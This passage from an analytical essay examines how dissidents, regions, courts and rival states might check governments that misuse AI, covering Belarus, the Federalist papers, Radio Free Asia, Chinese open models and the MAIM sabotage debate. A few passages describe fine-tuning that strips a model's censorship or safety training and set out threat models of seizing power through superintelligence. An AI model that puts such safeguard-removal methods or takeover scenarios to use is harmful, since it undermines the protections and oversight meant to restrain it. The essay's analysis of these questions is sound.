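There is also a case for removing the companies' veto, because a company that can stop a government from abusing AI can also use that power for its own ends. If a few companies could bring down any government by refusing to supply it, they would themselves be a danger to democracy. Open weights reduce that danger by letting governments run models without the companies' permission, but this also frees a ruler from the companies' limits.

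### Unmasking the police in Belarus

A dissident network has nothing to sell to the ruler, so it has to obstruct the people and systems he relies on. The most thorough test of this has taken place in Belarus since August 2020, when Alexander Lukashenko claimed 80% of the vote in a presidential election and riot police, many of them masked, beat and arrested protesters.

The masks mattered because an officer whose neighbours can't recognise him has less reason to refuse an order. In September 2020 hackers passed the names of more than 1,000 police employees to the opposition channel Nexta, which published them on Telegram. The same month Andrew Maximov, a Belarusian software developer living in Los Angeles, released a video of a face recognition program matching masked officers with other photographs of them. He said the program needed only about a third of a face to be visible. One person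 abroad had shown how to remove a protection thousands of officers relied on, using the kind of tool that governments usually use against protesters.

A program that identifies officers by their faces can name the wrong man, especially when a mask hides most of his face. He or his family may then receive threats over something he never did.

The Cyber Partisans, a group of a few dozen volunteers that formed at about the same time, attacked the state's own computer systems. In 2021 the group said it had broken into Interior Ministry databases and taken passport records, secret recordings of phone calls and the details of people who had informed on their neighbours. Investigative reporters have since used some of the group's data. In January 2022 it encrypted servers of the state railway and offered to restore them if the government freed 50 political prisoners who needed medical care and kept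 Russian troops out of the country. The government did neither, and a month later Russia invaded Ukraine, partly from Belarus. In 2024 the group claimed to have the files of more than 8,600 employees of Belarus's security service, the KGB, and offered a chatbot that would identify officers from photographs.

These attacks embarrassed the government, disrupted railway ticketing and forced officials to repair and secure their systems. A few officers resigned, and some of them helped the opposition from abroad. But repression got worse. The human rights group Viasna counted fewer than 200 political prisoners at the beginning of 2021 and more than 1,400 two years later. Courts gave long sentences to people accused of leaking officers' details. Larger releases came in 2025, when American envoys negotiated them in exchange for sanctions relief. The police might have been even more violent if they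 had felt anonymous, but these figures are no evidence of that.

Lukashenko could do without the officers who left, because the great majority stayed. Exposure may have helped to keep them, because an officer whom the opposition has identified can expect a trial, or worse, if the government falls, so his safety depends on its survival. Montesinos's films of the people he bribed had a similar effect in Peru until one of the films became public. A network that wants officers to defect would therefore do better to offer them a way out, such as leniency for those who resign or provide evidence, and to publish the names only of those who have committed serious crimes.

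The ruler was more vulnerable to the workers of the large state factories, because he could not have replaced all of them quickly. Some of them went on strike in August 2020, but the strikes faded within weeks under threats of dismissal and arrest. Without the strikes, the hackers' work was a nuisance that the government could tolerate. AI is likely to make the hackers' part of such a campaign easier, but it does little for the strikers and may reduce the number of workers and police a ruler needs.

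### Regions as defenders: the Federalist argument

An opposition region already has officials, courts, tax revenue and often police, so it starts with the organisation that dissidents lack. Alexander Hamilton and James Madison stressed this advantage in the Federalist papers, essays of 1787 and 1788 that urged Americans to ratify their Constitution. In No. 28 Hamilton wrote that if the rulers of a country without regional governments turned on the people, citizens would have to take up arms "without concert, without system, without resource". In a federation, he argued, the states could detect the danger from a distance, tell one another and organise their opposition. If the federal army defeated one state, distant ones could resist with fresh forces.

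Madison went further in No. 46. He argued that federal attempts to take power from the states would be "signals of general alarm", and that every state government would join the common cause. In his account the federal abuse itself alarms the states, though a state that resists loudly can help others notice it.

Madison did not think one state would usually be enough. Its citizens could refuse to cooperate with federal officers and its legislature could create obstacles. He called these "difficulties not to be despised" in any one state and serious impediments in a large one. The obstruction would be more than the federal government was willing to face only when several neighbouring states agreed. In public goods terms, Madison was describing something close to a threshold good, with large states counting for more than small ones.

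Madison's confidence that the states could resist a federal army also rested on numbers. He estimated that a country could support a standing army of at most one in every hundred inhabitants, which for the United States meant 25,000 to 30,000 soldiers. The state militias opposing them would number nearly half a million, about 17 to 20 men for each soldier. Modern governments' advantage in equipment had made that comparison doubtful long before AI, and armed drones that let one soldier do the work of many would weaken it further. His argument about cooperation remains, but its strength depends on how much the central government needs the states' officials.

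### From 1798 to driving licences

Madison's prediction failed its first serious test. In 1798 Congress passed the Sedition Act, which made it a crime to publish false and malicious criticism of the government, and prosecutors used it against editors who supported the opposition. Thomas Jefferson, then vice-president, secretly drafted resolutions for Kentucky that declared the act void, along with the Alien Acts, which let the president deport foreigners he considered dangerous. Madison secretly drafted milder ones for Virginia. Both states asked the others to join them.

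No other state endorsed the Kentucky and Virginia resolutions against the Alien Friends Act and the Sedition Act. Several northern legislatures replied that federal courts, not states, should judge federal laws. The Federalist party controlled many of these legislatures, and it had passed the acts and benefited from them, as the favoured group does in Weingast's game. Federal prosecutors, judges and juries could also enforce the acts without the states' help. The acts ended because Congress had given them time limits and because Jefferson won the presidency in the election of 1800. He pardoned the people convicted under the Sedition Act. The resolutions may have helped his campaign, but they did almost nothing to obstruct the acts.

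A dispute over identity documents went better for the states. The REAL ID Act of 2005 set federal standards for driving licences and required each state to give the others electronic access to its licence database. In January 2007 Maine's legislature refused to take part, and about two dozen states went on to pass laws or resolutions against the act. The federal government repeatedly postponed the original 2008 deadline, and airports began to enforce the standards only in May 2025. Cost and the pandemic caused part of the delay, and most states eventually complied. But for years one state's refusal worked roughly as Madison had expected, because the federal government had no offices of its own to issue driving licences and needed the states to do it.

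Since 1997, the US Supreme Court has held that the federal government may not order state officers to carry out a federal programme. Every state can therefore lawfully refuse to help, which matters most when the programme needs local police or records. AI could make refusal matter less. If an agency can buy location data from brokers and use software to pick out the people it wants, it needs fewer local officers who know the town, though it would still need people to make the arrests.

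A region can also be the abuser. In 1832 South Carolina claimed a right to nullify federal law, and in the 1950s southern states invoked the doctrines of 1798 to resist school desegregation. A rule that lets a region obstruct a tyrannical central government also lets it obstruct one that is protecting the region's own citizens.

### Whether one plaintiff protects everyone

A region or a citizen can also go to court, where procedural rules determine how many people a victory protects. Until 2025, American federal judges often issued nationwide injunctions, which stopped the government from applying a policy to anyone while a case continued. Under that practice a successful lawsuit was a best-shot good, because one plaintiff before one judge could protect the whole country.

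The Supreme Court largely ended nationwide injunctions in Trump v. CASA on 27 June 2025. Judges in three states had blocked Trump's order denying citizenship to some children born in the United States, and had done so nationwide, after individuals, organisations and states sued. By six votes to three, the Court held that such injunctions probably exceed the powers Congress gave the federal courts. A judge may grant complete relief to those who sue, but may not protect everybody else merely because the policy looks unlawful. The Court did not decide whether the order itself was lawful.

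Suppose 20 plaintiffs separately challenge a surveillance programme, each with an independent 30% chance of winning an early order. Under the old practice, one judge could block the programme for everyone, and the chance that at least one would do so was about 99.9%. Under the new rule, each plaintiff has a 30% chance of winning protection for herself, and people who don't sue get none. Supporters of the majority objected to the old practice because a government with a 70% chance of winning in each courtroom would almost always have had its policy blocked, and opponents could improve their odds by choosing sympathetic judges. Presidents of both parties had made the same complaint. The dissenting justices answered that the government could now keep applying an unlawful policy to anyone without a lawyer.

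The ruling left other routes open. A plaintiff can sue on behalf of a whole class, and two weeks later a judge in New Hampshire used a class action to protect children across the country from the citizenship order. But a class has to meet stricter conditions, which may be hard if the programme treats people in many different ways. The Court also left lower courts to decide how broad an order must be to give a state complete relief. This may make an opposition state a more valuable plaintiff than any citizen, because a judge may find that protecting the state requires stopping the policy elsewhere too.

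Secrecy also makes surveillance hard to challenge in court. In Clapper v. Amnesty International (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a wiretapping law because the lawyers, journalists and human rights workers who brought it could not show that the government was certain to intercept their own calls. If each person must sue to protect herself, and can sue only if she can prove that the software picked her out, hardly anyone may be able to challenge a secret programme. A clerk who leaked a list of names would give everyone on it grounds to sue, which no single lawsuit could do.

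### What a region gains from its own models

A region, like a dissident, can use an open model without the risk that a provider cuts off access under government pressure. In February 2026, Trump's order applied only to federal agencies and Hegseth's ban only to defence contractors, but a harsher government could threaten any company that served a rebellious state. A region can also adapt an open model to its own languages and laws.

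A region's greater advantage may be its lawful access to records that a journalist could get only through a leak. Suppose a governor suspects that the interior ministry's software singles out people from her region, which has 10% of the country's population. The region's courts, hospitals and lawyers' associations hold hundreds of thousands of documents that mention arrests. An open model could read them in weeks and estimate how many of her citizens the police have questioned and why. If that number is 30% of the ministry's published national total, she has good reason to demand an explanation, though the ministry could reply that her region has more crime.

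Catalonia is the closest real example. Since 2020 its government has worked with the Barcelona Supercomputing Center on the Aina project, which builds text and speech models for Catalan and publishes them openly. The project aims to keep the language in use in digital services, not to resist Madrid, and there is no evidence that Catalonia has used the models politically. But it shows that a region of about eight million people can build its own models without waiting for an American company to support its language.

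It also shows how little independence that may bring. The Spanish government holds 60% of the consortium that runs the supercomputing centre, and the Catalan government 30%. In 2017, on the day before an independence referendum that Spain's constitutional court had suspended, Spanish police acting on a court order entered the Catalan government's computing centre and disabled the software for the vote. A month later the Spanish government dismissed the Catalan government and ran the region for seven months. Spain was enforcing its courts' rulings, so this was hardly tyranny, but a tyrant could seize a region's servers in the same way. Copies of the model weights stored abroad would survive such a raid, but the region's officials would still need somewhere to run them and a government to work for.

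## Rival states as the single defender

A central government can send police into a region's computing centre, but doing the same in a foreign state would risk war. The belief that one independent state can limit tyrants elsewhere is much older than AI, and it rests on the effects of people and news crossing borders.

### Refuge and comparison

Gibbon (1776), in *Of the Constitution of the Roman Empire in the Age of the Antonines*, a chapter of his history of Rome's decline, argued that the division of Europe into many states restrained the tyrants of his day. Someone who displeased a tyrant could cross a border, rebuild his fortune, complain freely and perhaps take revenge. The tyrant would also feel "a gentle restraint" from the example of other rulers, the advice of allies and the fear of enemies. Under Rome, the known world became "a safe and dreary prison" for the emperor's enemies.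 Beyond the frontiers an exile could expect only ocean, deserts, hostile tribes, and dependent kings who would hand him back to win the emperor's favour.

Refuge is close to a pure best-shot good, because an exile needs only one country to take her in. If each of 20 countries has a 90% chance of turning her away, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one accepts her is 88%. Their decisions aren't independent when the ruler is strong enough to press them all. Polish police held the Peruvian broadcaster Baruch Ivcher at Warsaw airport on Fujimori's behalf, much as Gibbon's dependent kings would have done for a Roman emperor. Under a single world government, there would be no other country to take her in. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* extends this point to ordinary citizens, who could no longer "vote with their feet".

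The economist Bryan Caplan applied the argument to totalitarian states, which try to control almost every part of life, in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He starts by noting that foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany, while Stalin and Mao ruled until they died. Misery did not bring down Stalin's or Mao's regime, since both were most secure while millions were starving. Their successors changed the regimes, and Caplan thinks the most likely reason is that top officials could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier.

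A regime can protect its officials from such doubts by isolating itself from other countries, but then it can't borrow foreign ideas, and it eventually falls so far behind that its neighbours can overthrow it at little risk to themselves. A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma because it would have no neighbours to envy or fall behind.

Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within 1,000 years and last at least 1,000 more. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of countries doesn't fall, and rises to 25% if it falls to one. He admits that these are guesses. If those were the only two possible outcomes for the number of countries, his 5% would mean that he gave a single government about a 20% chance.

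North Korea is the obvious difficulty for Caplan's argument. For decades it has had a freer and much richer neighbour that speaks the same language, yet power has passed twice within the ruling family without any liberalisation. It is also very poor, as Caplan would predict, but nuclear weapons and Chinese support have kept its neighbours from taking advantage of that. He accepts that comparison with freer countries puts much less pressure on merely authoritarian regimes, because many of them provide a reasonable standard of living.

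Caplan expected that better surveillance would do little to prolong a regime, because officials who might reform it keep their doubts to themselves. He worried more about brain scans and drugs that could reveal or remove such doubts. Rulers can already try a crude substitute for the brain scan by having a language model rate an official's loyalty from years of his messages.

### Radio Free Asia

The comparison that Gibbon and Caplan rely on works only if news gets across the border, and a rival state can pay for reporting that gets it there. Radio Free Asia (RFA), which the US Congress has funded since 1996, reports in the languages of places where the government controls the press, including China, North Korea and Vietnam. In 2017 journalists in its Uyghur service, working from Washington, telephoned police stations in Xinjiang and got officers to talk about the detention camps there, well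 before most of the world's press covered them. Chinese police detained relatives of several of these journalists. Such a service would be close to ideal for the clerk with the transport orders, because its reporters speak her language, know the region and are hard for her government to arrest.

On 14 March 2025 President Trump ordered the US Agency for Global Media, which funds Radio Free Asia (RFA), to shrink to the minimum the law allows. The agency cancelled RFA's grant the next day. Hu Xijin, a former editor of China's state-run Global Times, celebrated the cuts as soon as they were announced. RFA sued, and a federal judge ordered the agency to restore the money, but an appeals court suspended his order. RFA laid off most of its staff in May and stopped producing news at the end of October. In February 2026, after Congress approved new money, RFA, by then a much smaller organisation,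 said that it was broadcasting to China again in Mandarin, Tibetan and Uyghur.

The administration called its foreign broadcasters wasteful and biased, and a government may reasonably decide that it doesn't want to run radio stations. But listeners in Xinjiang lost RFA just as they would have if Beijing had shut it down. RFA had survived years of jamming and arrests, yet its own sponsor silenced it in under eight months, at no cost to the Chinese government. Besley and Prat did not consider this weakness of foreign-owned outlets, whose owners may lose interest for reasons that have nothing to do with the ruler.

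If a sponsor has a 5% chance of withdrawing each year, there is a 36% chance that it is still paying after 20 years. With three independent sponsors, the chance that at least one is still paying is about 74%. News in Mandarin has several sponsors, including Britain and Germany. RFA describes its Uyghur service as the only independent one in the world, so when its sponsor withdrew, Uyghurs had no other.

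Open models could help a few laid-off reporters continue their work by transcribing and translating for them, but models tend to be weakest in languages with little training text, such as Uyghur. Models also cannot replace a reporter whose accent and local knowledge persuade a police officer to keep talking.

Even a reliable broadcaster may not weaken a ruler. Most East Germans could watch West German television, but people around Dresden could not receive it. In surveys from the late 1980s, the political scientists Holger Lutz Kern and Jens Hainmueller found that those who could watch it were more satisfied with the East German regime. They think the broadcasts made life under communism more bearable. This is evidence against expecting ordinary viewers to draw Caplan's comparison, though his own argument depends mainly on what officials think.

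### Chinese open models as outside supply

A rival state's companies can also supply tools. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai publish models that anyone abroad can download. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face estimated that Chinese models made up about 17% of downloads in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American ones. Hugging Face relied on a Chinese model to investigate the break-in of July 2026.

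Most countries could not easily replace this supply. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 count that found public cloud regions, the data-centre sites where cloud companies rent out computers, in only 39 countries. Only 30 of them offered the graphics processors (GPUs) that AI models normally need. China and the United States had 49 of these GPU sites, and the rest of the world had 52. The United States also had about three-quarters of the total performance of the world's GPU clusters, and China about 15%. Other countries can rarely train a leading model, but they can download a smaller one and adapt it on ordinary computers. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that if Western governments restrict open models without offering an alternative, users will move to unsupervised channels and to suppliers outside Western rules.

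The Chinese companies want customers and influence, and they have no known interest in helping dissidents. Their motives hardly matter to a defender in Caracas or Cairo, because even Beijing cannot switch off the copy of the model on her laptop.

It matters much more for a defender in China, because developers there train their models to follow the official line. In a study published in 2026, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to models from China and elsewhere. DeepSeek's refused about 36% of them, while OpenAI's and Meta's refused fewer than 3%. In September 2025 CAISI, a US government testing centre, reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Communist Party claims four times as often as American ones. CAISI belongs to a rival government, so its result calls for some caution, but it agrees with the academic work. Ali Naseh and colleagues found in *R1dacted*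 (2025) that DeepSeek-R1 refuses sensitive questions even when people run it on their own machines, so at least part of the censorship is in the weights.

Users can remove much of this censorship by retraining the model. The American search company Perplexity did so with R1 in February 2025, using about 40,000 prompts on some 300 topics that Chinese censors restrict, and published the result. This ease of retraining also worries opponents of open weights. Gomes recounts an experiment in which ten training examples, costing less than 20 cents, undid the safety training of an OpenAI model.

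When a model refuses, the user at least knows that something is missing. A clerk in Xinjiang has more to fear from a model that summarises her transport orders but leaves out the line about the camp. She can test for this by planting a few invented orders that mention prisoners and checking whether the summary includes them, but the test only covers the kinds of omission she thinks of.

The supply also depends on the United States, because most people outside China get these models from Hugging Face, an American company. In July 2026 the Trump administration weighed measures against open models, which the companies in Constantin's report opposed. The effect of such measures would depend on their form. A rule against using Chinese models in American agencies would not affect a reporter in Cairo, but a rule against hosting them would send her to Alibaba's platform in China, whose operators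 could see her internet address, or to an unofficial copy, whose hash she would have to check.

If Beijing told its companies to stop publishing model weights, a defender who had already downloaded a model could keep using it and would lose only later versions. Radio Free Asia's listeners, by contrast, lost their news the day it stopped broadcasting.

### The threat of sabotage

The strongest threat a rival can make is force. In a footnote, Caplan reports a suggestion by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that a breakthrough in AI might let one state subjugate the rest. He thought it highly implausible, because modern communications would prevent the first state from keeping its monopoly long enough. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang took the danger much more seriously. They argued that rival states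 would prevent it by sabotage, and called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate the reasoning, which has four steps:

1. A state that hands AI research entirely to AI systems might improve them so quickly that it reaches superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly every mental task) while its rivals are left far behind.
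2. Superintelligence could produce weapons that defeat even nuclear deterrence, so a state that had it alone could dominate all the others.
3. Rivals cannot rely on that state's promises. They would rather disrupt the project, first by spying and covert interference with training, then by open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres.
4. A state that expects this has much less to gain from trying, and holds back.

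*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that sabotage is possible because data centres are too large and hot to hide underground easily, security at most AI companies is lax, and a few states could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. One capable rival is enough, so this defence is a best-shot good, and it is the only case in which a lone defender could stop an abuse. The paper also proposes measures to keep the standoff stable, such as agreed steps of escalation, data centres far from cities, and inspections. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that mutual threats of sabotage may arise by default, and that they are stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can disrupt it.

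The hardest part of checking a rival state may be seeing enough of its AI progress. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm, as American officials did when DeepSeek-R1 surprised them in January 2025. Progress may come in sudden jumps and across many laboratories, and spying on a rival's progress is hard to tell apart from stealing its secrets. A state may therefore miss a real bid for dominance or attack a harmless project. It may even attack first because it fears that its rival is about to attack by mistake.

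Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without their proposal, and that clear warnings and inspections would reduce them. This is a fair answer to the charge that they created the problem, but it doesn't show that inspections would be good enough. They want several states to have the means of sabotage, and more rivals would also mean more mistakes. Suppose each rival has a 50% chance of stopping a real bid and a 2% chance each year of attacking a harmless project by mistake. Over ten years, a single rival would have an 18% chance of making at least one mistaken attack. Five independent rivals would have a 97% chance of stopping the bid, but a 64% chance of making at least one mistaken attack in ten years.

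Other critics doubt that the threat would deter anyone. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, question whether one state could gain a decisive lead, and point out that AI sabotage would lack the reliable retaliation behind nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that their scheme doesn't depend on retaliation, because the rival disrupts the project before it succeeds. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, object that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well try. The reply is that protecting a project against sabotage takes money and time from research, and that doing so while refusing inspections would reveal the state's intentions.

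*Refining MAIM* focuses on timing. David Abecassis wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for an international halt to such projects. The scheme works only if there is a level of progress that rivals can detect and interrupt in time to prevent superintelligence. Abecassis thinks fully automated AI research might reach superintelligence in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months to years, and that states could set earlier limits if progress turned out to be faster. Whether the scheme would work depends heavily on who is right, and nobody has yet observed fully automated AI research.

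The standoff could also become more dangerous. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), if projects became resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Erica Lonergan, in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025), cites the proposal as an example of the hype about AI and strategic stability. If she is right that the power of such systems is exaggerated, a state might start a war to prevent something that would not have happened anyway.

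### World domination and tyranny at home

Even if the threat worked perfectly, it would stop a state only from using superintelligence to dominate the world. It would not stop the clerk's government, because software that reads citizens' messages and ranks suspects needs no superintelligence, and much of it runs on models that anyone can download. No rival has a reason to bomb a data centre just because a ministry uses it against the country's own people, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to spare data centres that run ordinary AI services. Two governments could therefore deter each other for decades while each used AI to suppress all opposition at home.

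A rival state might protect another country's citizens directly in one case. If a company or faction tried to seize power in its own country by secretly developing superintelligence, as in the scenario that Stix and colleagues describe, foreign intelligence agencies might notice before the public did. They would sabotage the project for their own safety, and the country's citizens would benefit by accident.

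The scheme also helps indirectly by keeping more than one state independent. This preserves the foreign refuge Gibbon described and the comparison with other societies Caplan described, but only if at least one surviving state is worth fleeing to.

### When the rival is a tyranny too

Caplan considers the world of George Orwell's *1984*, in which three totalitarian states are permanently at war. Their officials would keep their faith because they would see only poverty and fear abroad, and Orwell thought the states would "prop one another up" through their conflict. Caplan concludes that a few totalitarian rivals do not check each other. He would welcome more countries, because each new one adds a chance that one of them liberalises and makes the others look bad.

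An authoritarian rival can still help people outside its borders, because it gains from embarrassing its opponents. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans, and Russia has sheltered him ever since. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. Russia's protection helped Snowden more than it helped the story, since newspapers had begun publishing before he reached Moscow. Russia would not have sheltered a Russian who did the same to its own security service.

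Propaganda can also do good when it is true. During the Cold War the Soviet Union publicized racial segregation in the United States. In 1952 the US Justice Department urged the Supreme Court to end segregation in schools and warned that discrimination "furnishes grist for the Communist propaganda mills". The court did so in 1954. Moscow's criticism was only one of many pressures, and it could help because America had independent judges and a citizens' movement demanding the change. The Soviet government was then holding more than two million people in camps and colonies.

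A rival state is an unreliable defender because it helps whoever is useful to it at the moment. A defender in Myanmar could be reading leaked files with a Chinese model while evading a filter from Geedge, another Chinese company.

Force has ended tyrannies, including some that no one inside could remove. The Khmer Rouge killed roughly a fifth to a quarter of Cambodia's people in under four years. Vietnam, a one-party communist state, invaded at the end of 1978, mainly because the Khmer Rouge had been attacking its border villages, and drove them from the capital within two weeks. One rival state was enough to end the killing, but its invasion led to another war. China, which had backed the Khmer Rouge, attacked Vietnam, and tens of thousands of people died. Vietnamese troops stayed in Cambodia for about ten years. The American capture of Maduro killed far fewer people, but his vice-president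 took over.

No rival state can safely attack a government with nuclear weapons. Rivals can embarrass a tyrant who has them, and his opponents may find shelter, news and software abroad, but he has little reason to fear that a foreign army will invade over how he treats his own citizens. Expecting foreign help can also endanger those citizens, because a ruler who believes that a rival is supporting them may treat every dissident as a foreign agent.
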